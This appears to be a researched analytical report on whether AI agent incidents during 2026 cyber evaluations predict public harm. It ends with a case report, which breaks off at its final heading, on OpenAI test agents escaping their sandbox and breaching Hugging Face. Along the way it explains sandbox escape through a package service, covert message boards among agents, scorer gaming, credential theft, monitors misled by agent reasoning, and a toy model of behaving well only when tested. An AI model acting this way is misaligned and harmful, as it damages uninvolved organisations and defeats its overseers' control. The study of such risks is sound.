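# Do AI incidents in testing predict harm once agents are in public use?

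## Terms and background: test incidents, public harm and prediction

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and in some tests they instruct a model to break into computer systems. In the summer of 2026 three organisations disclosed that models under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems or real people. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis published soon afterwards by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, discussed all three disclosures and saw a worrying convergence of behaviour. In all three cases the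 testers had switched off some of the protections that are in place for customers. Some people therefore think the incidents are weak evidence about products, while others see them as an early look at what the same models will do in wide use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but warned that such behaviour could become more common as models grow more capable and more accessible.

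### Agents and cyber evaluations

Scientific American defines an agent as a model that has tools and works through many steps by itself. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sets standing instructions and limits, passes the model's text to the tools as commands, and feeds back the results. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the July events, the tools in its research environment were a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

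Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security staff also use for training. The tester invents a scenario, hides a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine in the network, and tells the agent to break in and fetch it, without saying how. Larger exercises run on cyber ranges, which simulate real networks. Designers deliberately make these realistic, so, as Anthropic pointed out, a model can't tell from a convincing company website or login page that it has left the exercise.

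An automated scorer determines whether a run counts as a success. Checking a retrieved flag is quick, so testers can repeat an exercise hundreds of times without a person reading each attempt. But the scorer checks only the evidence it receives, so an agent that gets the answer without doing the hacking may also pass. This happens in practice. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents in the OpenAI case worked for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats.

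These tests take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. The degree of isolation varies, because an agent that has to install software needs some connection to the outside. OpenAI's test environment gave its agents no direct internet access, only an internal service that fetched software packages for them. Anthropic intended its environments to be closed and told its models that they were. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. AISI had judged the risk of allowing access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account,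 did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Production safeguards are the filters, standing instructions, reviews and monitoring that a company applies to a released model. One of the filters is the cyber classifier, which detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests or outputs. If a tester leaves it on and the agent fails to capture the flag, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. The tester wants to measure the skill because attackers look for prompts that get past filters, and because the company has to decide how strong its filters need to be. OpenAI said it ran tests without production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities" and design safeguards from that estimate. Anthropic gave the same reason and added that such testing is safe only if the tester contains it properly.

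"Safeguards off" meant something different for each of the three testers. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. Anthropic ran its models without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful work. OpenAI ran its models with what it called reduced cyber refusals, so they turned down hacking tasks less often than usual, and without the system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic reviews that its products have. These changes affect prediction differently, because removing a classifier, which is separate from the model, leaves the model's inclinations as they were, while lowering its refusal rate changes how it tends to behave.

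### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do at its best, and propensity is how often it does something in a given kind of situation. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open most front doors but presumably a low propensity to open them without permission.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. The standard model of capability, taken from the theory of school and aptitude tests, is

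P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as badly as too little, so the researchers multiplied two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range in which it helps with the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

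The team then used prompts to push six families of language models towards one pole or the other of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They estimated θ from the answers. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks that the team had held back, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. This is decent support for treating propensity as measurable, but it falls short of forecasting hacking, since the team tested only these four tendencies and the purpose-built tests were easy multiple-choice questions. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the list to 28 propensities, mostly from human psychology. The list includes conscientiousness and need for power but nothing that directly measures willingness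 to break out of a sandbox. They also noted that a given propensity predicts behaviour only in some situations.

A cyber evaluation run with filters off measures capability, and one clean success is strong evidence that the model can do the task. If an agent does something it was not supposed to do during such a test, that also gives some evidence about its propensity, or what it tends to do, though the test was set up for another purpose. Measuring propensity takes many runs in situations that resemble the ones of interest.

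It also depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In a hacking exercise, though, suspecting a test can make its behavior worse, because a model that mistakes a real server for a simulated one may attack it more freely.

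### Where the harm arises and who intends it

Public deployment is the release of a model to customers or the general public. Internal deployment is its use for real work inside the company that built it, often before or without a public release. AISI adds a middle category, access for trusted partners. The July events happened during evaluations, so they fit none of these categories, but they are closer to internal deployment, where a model may work near the company's own systems. OpenAI's agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a named product model, and partly on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An incident could therefore help predict what will happen inside the company but be a poor guide to what customers will see.

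Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm, while overreach is an agent itself going beyond its intended scope. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogues cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and scores each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded that scope. Its examples include breaking out of sandboxes, circumventing safeguards and acquiring resources that the agent was not meant to have (METR, 2026).

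METR's definition of overreach requires the agent to act knowingly. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration made that untrue. A model that breaks into a real company believing it is fictional does harm without overreach in METR's sense, at least until it recognises its mistake. The same event can still be evidence about misuse, because it shows a skill that a criminal could use on purpose. A test incident may therefore be a warning about both overreach and misuse, and evidence that the model was misled can weaken the first warning without affecting the second.

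### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines "incident" more narrowly than everyday use does. In its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the difference is between actual and potential harm. A near miss, which is an event that could have led to an incident but did not, counts as a hazard.

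Two of Perset and Aranda's clarifications matter for events in testing. Development can cause harm before a system is broadly deployed, for example through training on proprietary data in breach of copyright. Financial or reputational damage to an organisation also counts as harm to property. A test that involves no customers can therefore produce a full AI incident. Anthropic's cases look like incidents under these clarifications, since its models took credentials and data from real companies. AISI's most serious case, in which a human reviewer refused an agent's malicious code, looks like a near miss.

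The labels are less settled in practice. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents in which software assigns the categories, and it warns readers not to take the contents as its official view. One entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, covers the OpenAI and Anthropic events. It is labelled a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although the summary above the label mentions security breaches. Another, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers only the Anthropic events and is labelled an "incident". Anyone counting incidents from such a database would get a different total depending on which entry they used for the Anthropic events.

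A test incident is any event during training or evaluation in which an agent acts outside the scope its operators set, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### Four meanings of "predict"

People who argue over whether test incidents predict public harm are often arguing about different predictions.

The weakest claim is that a kind of behaviour will occur at all. An agent in AISI's exercise invented false identities to deceive a stranger when nobody had asked it to. Before July 2026, one could doubt that an agent would do this. AISI claimed only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and said it could not yet tell how likely it was elsewhere.

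How often such incidents happen is much harder to establish. AISI found out-of-scope action in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The gap is weak evidence of whose models behave better, because the two organisations counted different things over different sets of runs. AISI repeated one difficult challenge with internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic searched every evaluation run in which a model could have reached the internet. Neither figure measures the rate in customer use, where most people never ask a model to break into a system. Even a low rate could still mean daily incidents, since a service handling a million comparable runs a day would produce about forty such events daily at Anthropic's rate.

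The severity of an incident depends heavily on things outside the model. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security checks removed it. If the checks had been slower, the same behaviour would probably have affected more systems. The damage in a test incident is therefore only one of the outcomes the behaviour could have had, and it may be milder than most.

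A prediction can also be about how harm will happen. Anthropic's models got into real companies largely through weak passwords and other basic failings, which suggests that an organisation should check for these first, even if it doesn't know how likely an attack is.

An incident may be strong evidence for one of these predictions and nearly worthless for another. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched their software packages. This shows that such agents can find and use a flaw of this kind while pursuing a test score. It is almost no help in estimating how often this would happen in public use, because the research prototype did most of the work. As for the route, the specific flaw matters little to a company that doesn't run that service, but agents could get out through a trusted intermediary wherever they have to install software.

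## The two arguments, and the conditions for carrying a test result over to public use

People who draw opposite conclusions from the 2026 incidents mostly agree on what the agents did, but disagree about which features of the tests will recur once millions of people use similar agents.

### The argument that public harm does not follow

The sceptical argument, at its strongest, has four premises.

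1. The agents overreached under unusual conditions. Someone had told them to hack, had switched off filters and in many cases had given them a broken or near-impossible task.
2. Customers seldom create that combination of conditions.
3. If a customer did create it, the safeguards on released products would stop most of the harmful actions.
4. A behaviour seen under one set of conditions is poor evidence of how often it happens without them.

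Conclusion: the incidents give little reason to expect similar harm from today's released products.

The first three premises come from the testers. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI said that AISI had run its tests under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". AISI agreed that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what it found, and its later tests on the transcripts mostly confirmed this. In September Anthropic added that the misbehaviour was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

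Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, put the first premise most plainly when she told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees the incidents as new cases of reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal but defeats the designer's purpose. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. She does expect harm, but sees the nearer danger in people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to lumping the incidents together because the agents had reached the internet in different ways, though he said they shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring.

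Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that the company saw similar breakouts in 2019. Its prototype was running on a co-founder's home network when it found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password on the web and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out, and it began scanning other systems. Antani accused the large AI companies of "fear-mongering". If agents have done this for seven years without a wave of public harm, that is some evidence that incidents in testing don't predict such harm, but it is weak because the 2019 prototype was presumably far less capable than current agents and few people had anything like it. Antani also advises companies to treat agents as they would a potentially disloyal employee, with limited permissions and a log of every action.

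Evan Peña of Armadin, another security company, told Axios that real networks contain databases, not the flags that agents look for in hacking exercises. That is a reason to doubt that habits from these exercises matter elsewhere. But Peña's team had to add rules to stop its agent from constantly looking for flags, so the habit evidently carried over until the team corrected it.

The first premise is somewhat weaker than it was in July. Anthropic originally described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents partly to the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and their willingness to risk harm to finish the task. AISI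 likewise found that faulty instructions could not explain everything, since in some runs the agent overreached even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The argument that the tests foreshadow public harm

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. Nobody told the agents to deceive strangers or attack uninvolved companies. They did so because it seemed useful for the task.
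2. Similar behaviour appeared in models from several developers and in tests with different faults. The cause therefore probably lies in how developers train agents, and released models go through the same kind of training.
3. The triggering conditions also occur outside tests. Customers set impossible tasks by accident, and attackers remove safeguards on purpose.
4. Agents are becoming more capable and more numerous, so something that is rare in any one run can still become common overall.

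Conclusion: unless training or safeguards improve, the public will meet the same behaviour.

AISI holds a cautious version of this. It stressed that it had seen few events under very specific conditions, but wrote that the incident indicated "a direction of travel" that needed immediate attention. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argued for the second premise. He told Scientific American that AI companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to get rid of such behaviour and still haven't managed it.

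OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains points for both arguments. It emphasised the reduced safeguards but also called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable. This prediction supports the third premise, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic's September assessment also used the phrase "warning shots", though it called the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

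Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the OpenAI case, wrote the most alarmed of the well-known essays on it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) relays some of what surprised Cotra: about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra argues from the trend. Six months before the July attack, the typical published case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test so its code would pass. Cotra felt the attack was more than halfway from there to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. After another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden, lasting foothold in the company's systems, and Cotra expected them to be capable of this within about six months.

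This forecast uses very few data points, and the worst published case also gets worse when people search harder for cases. But the sceptical argument is not really an answer to Cotra, because the harm would begin in internal deployment, where safeguards that a company applies only to its products would not stop it.

Some of the dispute is about wording, which doesn't change the forecast. In his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton responds to critics who say that an agent has no intent beyond its prompt. He argues that developers train agents to achieve objectives, that the agents go to increasing lengths to do so, and that a company under attack will hardly care whether its attacker is sentient. Techdirt dislikes the word "rogue" as much as Mitchell does but still takes the incidents seriously.

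### Where the two arguments part

Both sides can accept that the agents overreached without being instructed to, and that the test conditions were unusual. They disagree about whether the conditions that triggered the overreach occur only in tests. On this point, the second premise of the sceptical argument and the third premise of the opposing one can't both be true.

OpenAI's data show how much the misbehaviour depended on the conditions. Before the incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks its agents were working on. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. This supports the sceptics, since it ties the misbehaviour to a particular kind of situation. However, impossible tasks also arise in ordinary use, such as when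 someone asks an assistant to fix a file that doesn't exist. The risk in public use depends on how often a customer's agent meets an impossible task while it also has internet access, plenty of time and weak safeguards, and nobody seems to have a good figure for this. Anthropic said that it doesn't know how often the conditions that set off the behaviour arise in deployment.

Part of the disagreement is also about timing. Both arguments may turn out to be true, because "not yet" refers to current products and "foreshadows" refers to later or more widely used ones.

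### What has to hold for a test result to carry over

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in public use from how it behaves in a test. The paper is mainly about sets of harmful prompts for chatbots, but the conditions apply equally to agents.

The test needs enough runs to separate a real difference from chance. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a widely used set of 520 prompts would detect it only about 23% of the time. The runs must also be roughly independent. If they come in groups of m similar runs, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

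n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they come closer to being one finding than four.

The test cases must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison measures wording and covers only ordinary users, so the test prompts might still be close to what real attackers type. The need for resemblance doesn't depend on this result. If harm occurs only in situations that make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use. Likewise, if a test consists almost entirely of situations that trigger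 harm and real use never includes one, a high rate in the test puts no lower limit on harm in use. Carrying a rate over in either direction requires a further assumption about how the two settings are related.

Finally, the result must generalise beyond the cases in the test. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rephrases it in the past tense or in another language. For the 2026 incidents, the question is whether models overreach only in hacking exercises. Anthropic built scenarios around ordinary software and data work and found that Mythos 5, the model behind its worst incident, tried to cross its sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. So Mythos 5 did not need hacking instructions to overreach, at least in artificial scenarios.

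Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, distinguish the internal validity of a test from its external validity. A test has internal validity if the score reflects what the agent can really do, and external validity if that ability carries over to real work. They collected examples of both failing. Some agents looked up answers to hacking challenges on blogs, which inflated their scores. About half of the solutions that passed a popular programming test were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

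Mitchell's remark can also be expressed in Kaur's mathematics. Let q₁ be the chance that a test draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it draws such behaviour from an acceptably safe one. After seeing the harmful behaviour, a tester should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by q₁/q₀. If the two chances are 90% and 10%, the odds rise ninefold. If they are 90% and 85%, the odds rise by only 6%, because an acceptably safe model is almost as likely to behave the same way. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" amounts to saying that the test resembles the second case.

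The data don't fit that very well. Based on AISI's figures, Mythos 5 overreached in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models overreached in none of their 44 combined runs. In Anthropic's later re-creation of such an exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82% across eight models. So models differ under the same instructions. Some of the difference may come from capability, since a weaker agent may never get far enough to overreach. That explanation looks unlikely for the difference between Anthropic's newest models and Mythos 5.

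### Whether the model behaves the same way in both settings

Even a test that closely resembles real use is informative only if the model responds to both in the same way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls this the stationarity assumption. It holds that the model's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action based on the information available to it, is the same in testing and deployment, or similar enough.

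The policy π(a | x, r) gives the probability that the model takes action a in the visible situation x and the setting r, which is either "test" or "deployment". If r makes no difference, behaviour in a test carries over to the same situation in use. Otherwise, many policies fit the same test record, including some that behave well only in tests, and no finite number of tests can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro proved an upper limit on the gap in behaviour between the two settings. The limit depends on how much information about the setting is present in the parts of the model that drive its decisions. Training a model to ignore clues about the setting reduced the gap in several small experiments but couldn't guarantee eliminating it.

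More testing may not help, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) showed with an invented example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, and then lets customers use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once released. How much a clean result should reassure the company depends on what the assistant can tell about its situation.

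- Suppose a misaligned assistant simply writes insecure code 1% of the time, wherever it is. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean result is then very strong evidence of safety.
- Suppose it can always recognise a test. It behaves well in all 1,000 and badly afterwards. The company still has a 50% chance of having released a misaligned assistant, and a million tests would not change that.
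- Suppose it can never recognise a test. It has to choose one rate of misbehaviour, p, for both settings. The number of flaws it can expect to plant is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p, which is greatest when p is 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing and plants about ten flaws if it does. Here testing often catches the assistant and also restrains it when it slips through.
- Suppose most inputs look alike, but a few real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. The best plan for the assistant may be to behave well until it sees such a sign. If one use in 100 had one, it would plant about 100 flaws, and extra tests would never expose it.

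The result in the last case can reverse. If tests often contain signs that they are tests and real use doesn't, an input without such a sign is probably real, so the assistant misbehaves on it. Some tests will also lack a sign, so running more tests does improve the chance of catching the misbehaviour. Kovařík and colleagues present all this as a toy model, which assumes an AI that plans around its own testing and cares only about what happens after release. Anthropic found no evidence in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

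The toy model is about good behaviour in tests that may not last in public use. The 2026 incidents raise the opposite problem, because the bad behaviour occurred in tests and may not carry over. In Anthropic's re-creation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation. If that belief causes the behaviour, a rate measured in a simulated exercise is too high for agents that know their surroundings are real. But agents in public use can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did on the real internet. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Applying the test rate to public use would therefore require knowing how often deployed agents make that mistake, which can't be determined from the test incidents.

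### A simple model of expected harm

A product of five factors helps to separate what a test incident can and can't reveal:

expected harmful events = N × s × o × f × h

- N is the number of runs.
- s is the share of runs that contain a triggering situation, such as an impossible task with an open route to the internet.
- o is the chance that the agent overreaches in such a situation.
- f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it.
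- h is the chance that harm follows.

Each chance depends on the steps before it, so f is the chance that safeguards fail against an agent that is already overreaching. They may fail more often against such an agent than they do on average. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in its incident, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real.

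| Factor | What a test incident adds |
|---|---|
| Runs | Nothing. The company knows its own traffic. |
| Share with a triggering situation | An example of such a situation, but no rate for public use, since the tester chose the tasks. |
| Chance of overreach | Direct evidence, for that model and that kind of task. |
| Chance that safeguards fail | Almost nothing about safeguards that the tester had switched off. |
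| Chance of harm | A few outcomes, which depended partly on luck and on other people's defences. |

The two published rates can now go into the model. Anthropic's July count of six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. Counting three independent incidents instead gives 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 6.2. That range accounts only for chance, not for cases the search missed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which added a seventh run, in transcripts it had overlooked. AISI's count of 10 runs in 122 is 8%, with a range of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

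These rates are almost 2,000 times apart, but they can both be correct. With the safeguards off, each is roughly an estimate of s × o, and the testers chose very different values of s. If every AISI run contained a triggering situation, then o was 8%. The same o would produce Anthropic's rate if about one run in 1,900 contained such a situation. That seems quite possible, since most of the runs that Anthropic searched may have had nothing to push the agent outside the exercise. The models may also have differed in o, and we can't tell from the two totals alone how much of the gap comes from each factor.

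Anthropic's later figures support the same point. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The numerator had gone up by one, so the rate fell only because the denominator was much larger.

Now suppose that production safeguards cut the number of overreaches that get through by a factor of 100, about the drop OpenAI measured in one evaluation. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes a million runs and AISI's figure of 8% for the chance of overreach in a triggering situation.

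| Assumed share of runs with a triggering situation | Overreaches without safeguards | Overreaches after a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 82,000 | 820 |
| 1 in 1,900 | 43 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The middle row reproduces Anthropic's July rate. After the cut, a company with that rate would have about a 35% chance of seeing at least one overreach get through in a million runs. It would probably see none and might reasonably conclude that the tests had been a false alarm. Over a billion runs, about 430 overreaches would get through, and if one in ten did harm, there would be about 43 harmful events. The same rate therefore fits the sceptical argument at one scale of use and the opposing argument at another.

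The sceptics' argument requires values like those in the bottom row. If triggering situations are that rare and the safeguards work that well, only about eight overreaches would get through in a billion runs. The result depends almost entirely on s, the factor we can learn least about from test incidents.

If runs influence one another, the expected number of events is still correct, but the events come in clumps. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, and hundreds of them joined one attack. A company whose agents can communicate this way could have few incidents for many months and then many in a single week.

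In deliberate misuse, an attacker creates the triggering situation every time and asks for the harmful behaviour, so s is 1 and the agent's propensity to overreach hardly matters. If the attacker runs an open model without filters, f is close to 1 too. The remaining factors are the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds, and that chance depends heavily on the hacking skill the agents showed in the incidents. Someone can therefore agree with Mitchell that the agents only did what hacking agents do, and still take the incidents as a serious warning about attackers.

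### What one incident proves and what a clean test leaves open

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen. Kirgis and colleagues apply this to searches of agents' logs. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes databases may need only a few confirmed cases. Each is easy to check by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing cases.

A test without incidents doesn't prove that the true incident rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives the example of no harmful answers to 520 prompts, for which the limit is 0.57%. At that rate, a million comparable prompts would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. For the 44 AISI runs in which five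 models did nothing wrong, the limit is 6.6%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the same exercise, so those runs don't show that the five models are safer than Sol.

The asymmetry is strongest for the claim that something is possible, and one incident is weaker evidence than it looks of how often it happens. Kaur considered a model tested on 520 prompts and compared the hypothesis that it fails once in 1,000 prompts with the hypothesis that it fails once in 2,000. Starting from even odds, a clean test lowers the probability of the worse rate only to about 43%, and a single failure raises it only to about 61%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean test is the stronger evidence and lowers the probability of the worse rate to about 7%. A single failure then also favours the lower rate, because a model with the worse rate would be expected to fail about five times.

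Rare, serious harms are hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent runs without an incident. Even then, the tester would learn little about overreach if few of those runs put the agent in a situation that could trigger it. If one in 1,900 did, they would include only about 160 relevant trials, and the chance of overreach in such a situation could still be nearly 2%.

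## Case report: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Production systems are the ones that serve a company's users. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. None of the tasks targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI has since reconstructed what its agents did in the months before the break-in, so this case can also show whether earlier misbehaviour gave warning of it.

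### From a blocked spreadsheet to a message board

OpenAI's agents got their software packages from a program called Artifactory. On 20 April an agent saved a file of its own there, the first time OpenAI knows of an agent doing so. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent looked for a solution for a long time, then attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet through it, but the attack failed.

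Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on Artifactory in case another agent had the file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did this without hacking, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May, agents had used a vulnerability in Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly with information from the board. On the same day, agents that did have some web access found six publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

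The spreadsheet and protein file tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Mitchell's explanation, that the agents hacked because someone had told them to, may fit what happened in July, but it doesn't fit an agent that attacks a server because a link in a spreadsheet is dead. These models were still in training, though, and a finished product might have given up or asked for the file.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

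On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym found a new vulnerability in Artifactory and made themselves administrators. Over the next week they installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on it, and they shared logins and results on the board.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

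This continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. Responders then discovered the administrator account and the add-ons. They took the service offline, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable part and started a fresh copy. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

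### The intrusion

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of which ran for days. By a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again. By the end of that day, they had also built new message boards, this time by writing messages as folder names. An agent started the busiest board to get ideas after it had worked for hours and concluded that its task was impossible. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

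Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the events at OpenAI's offices with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They counted about 1,200 agents on this board and more than 70,000 messages and files up to 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit calculated flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the calculated flags. Instead, they attacked another company while trying to defeat the check.

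The attack grew out of a search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found that a specially prepared dataset could make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files. That afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one worker (a program that processes users' datasets) to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They ran part of the attack from a program they had taken control of two days earlier, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a password.

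OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also edited a private repository and submitted the change for review, but the change never entered the product. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face, working from its own records, recovered around 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July.

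At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents might therefore have done more damage if nothing had interrupted them.

### Discovery

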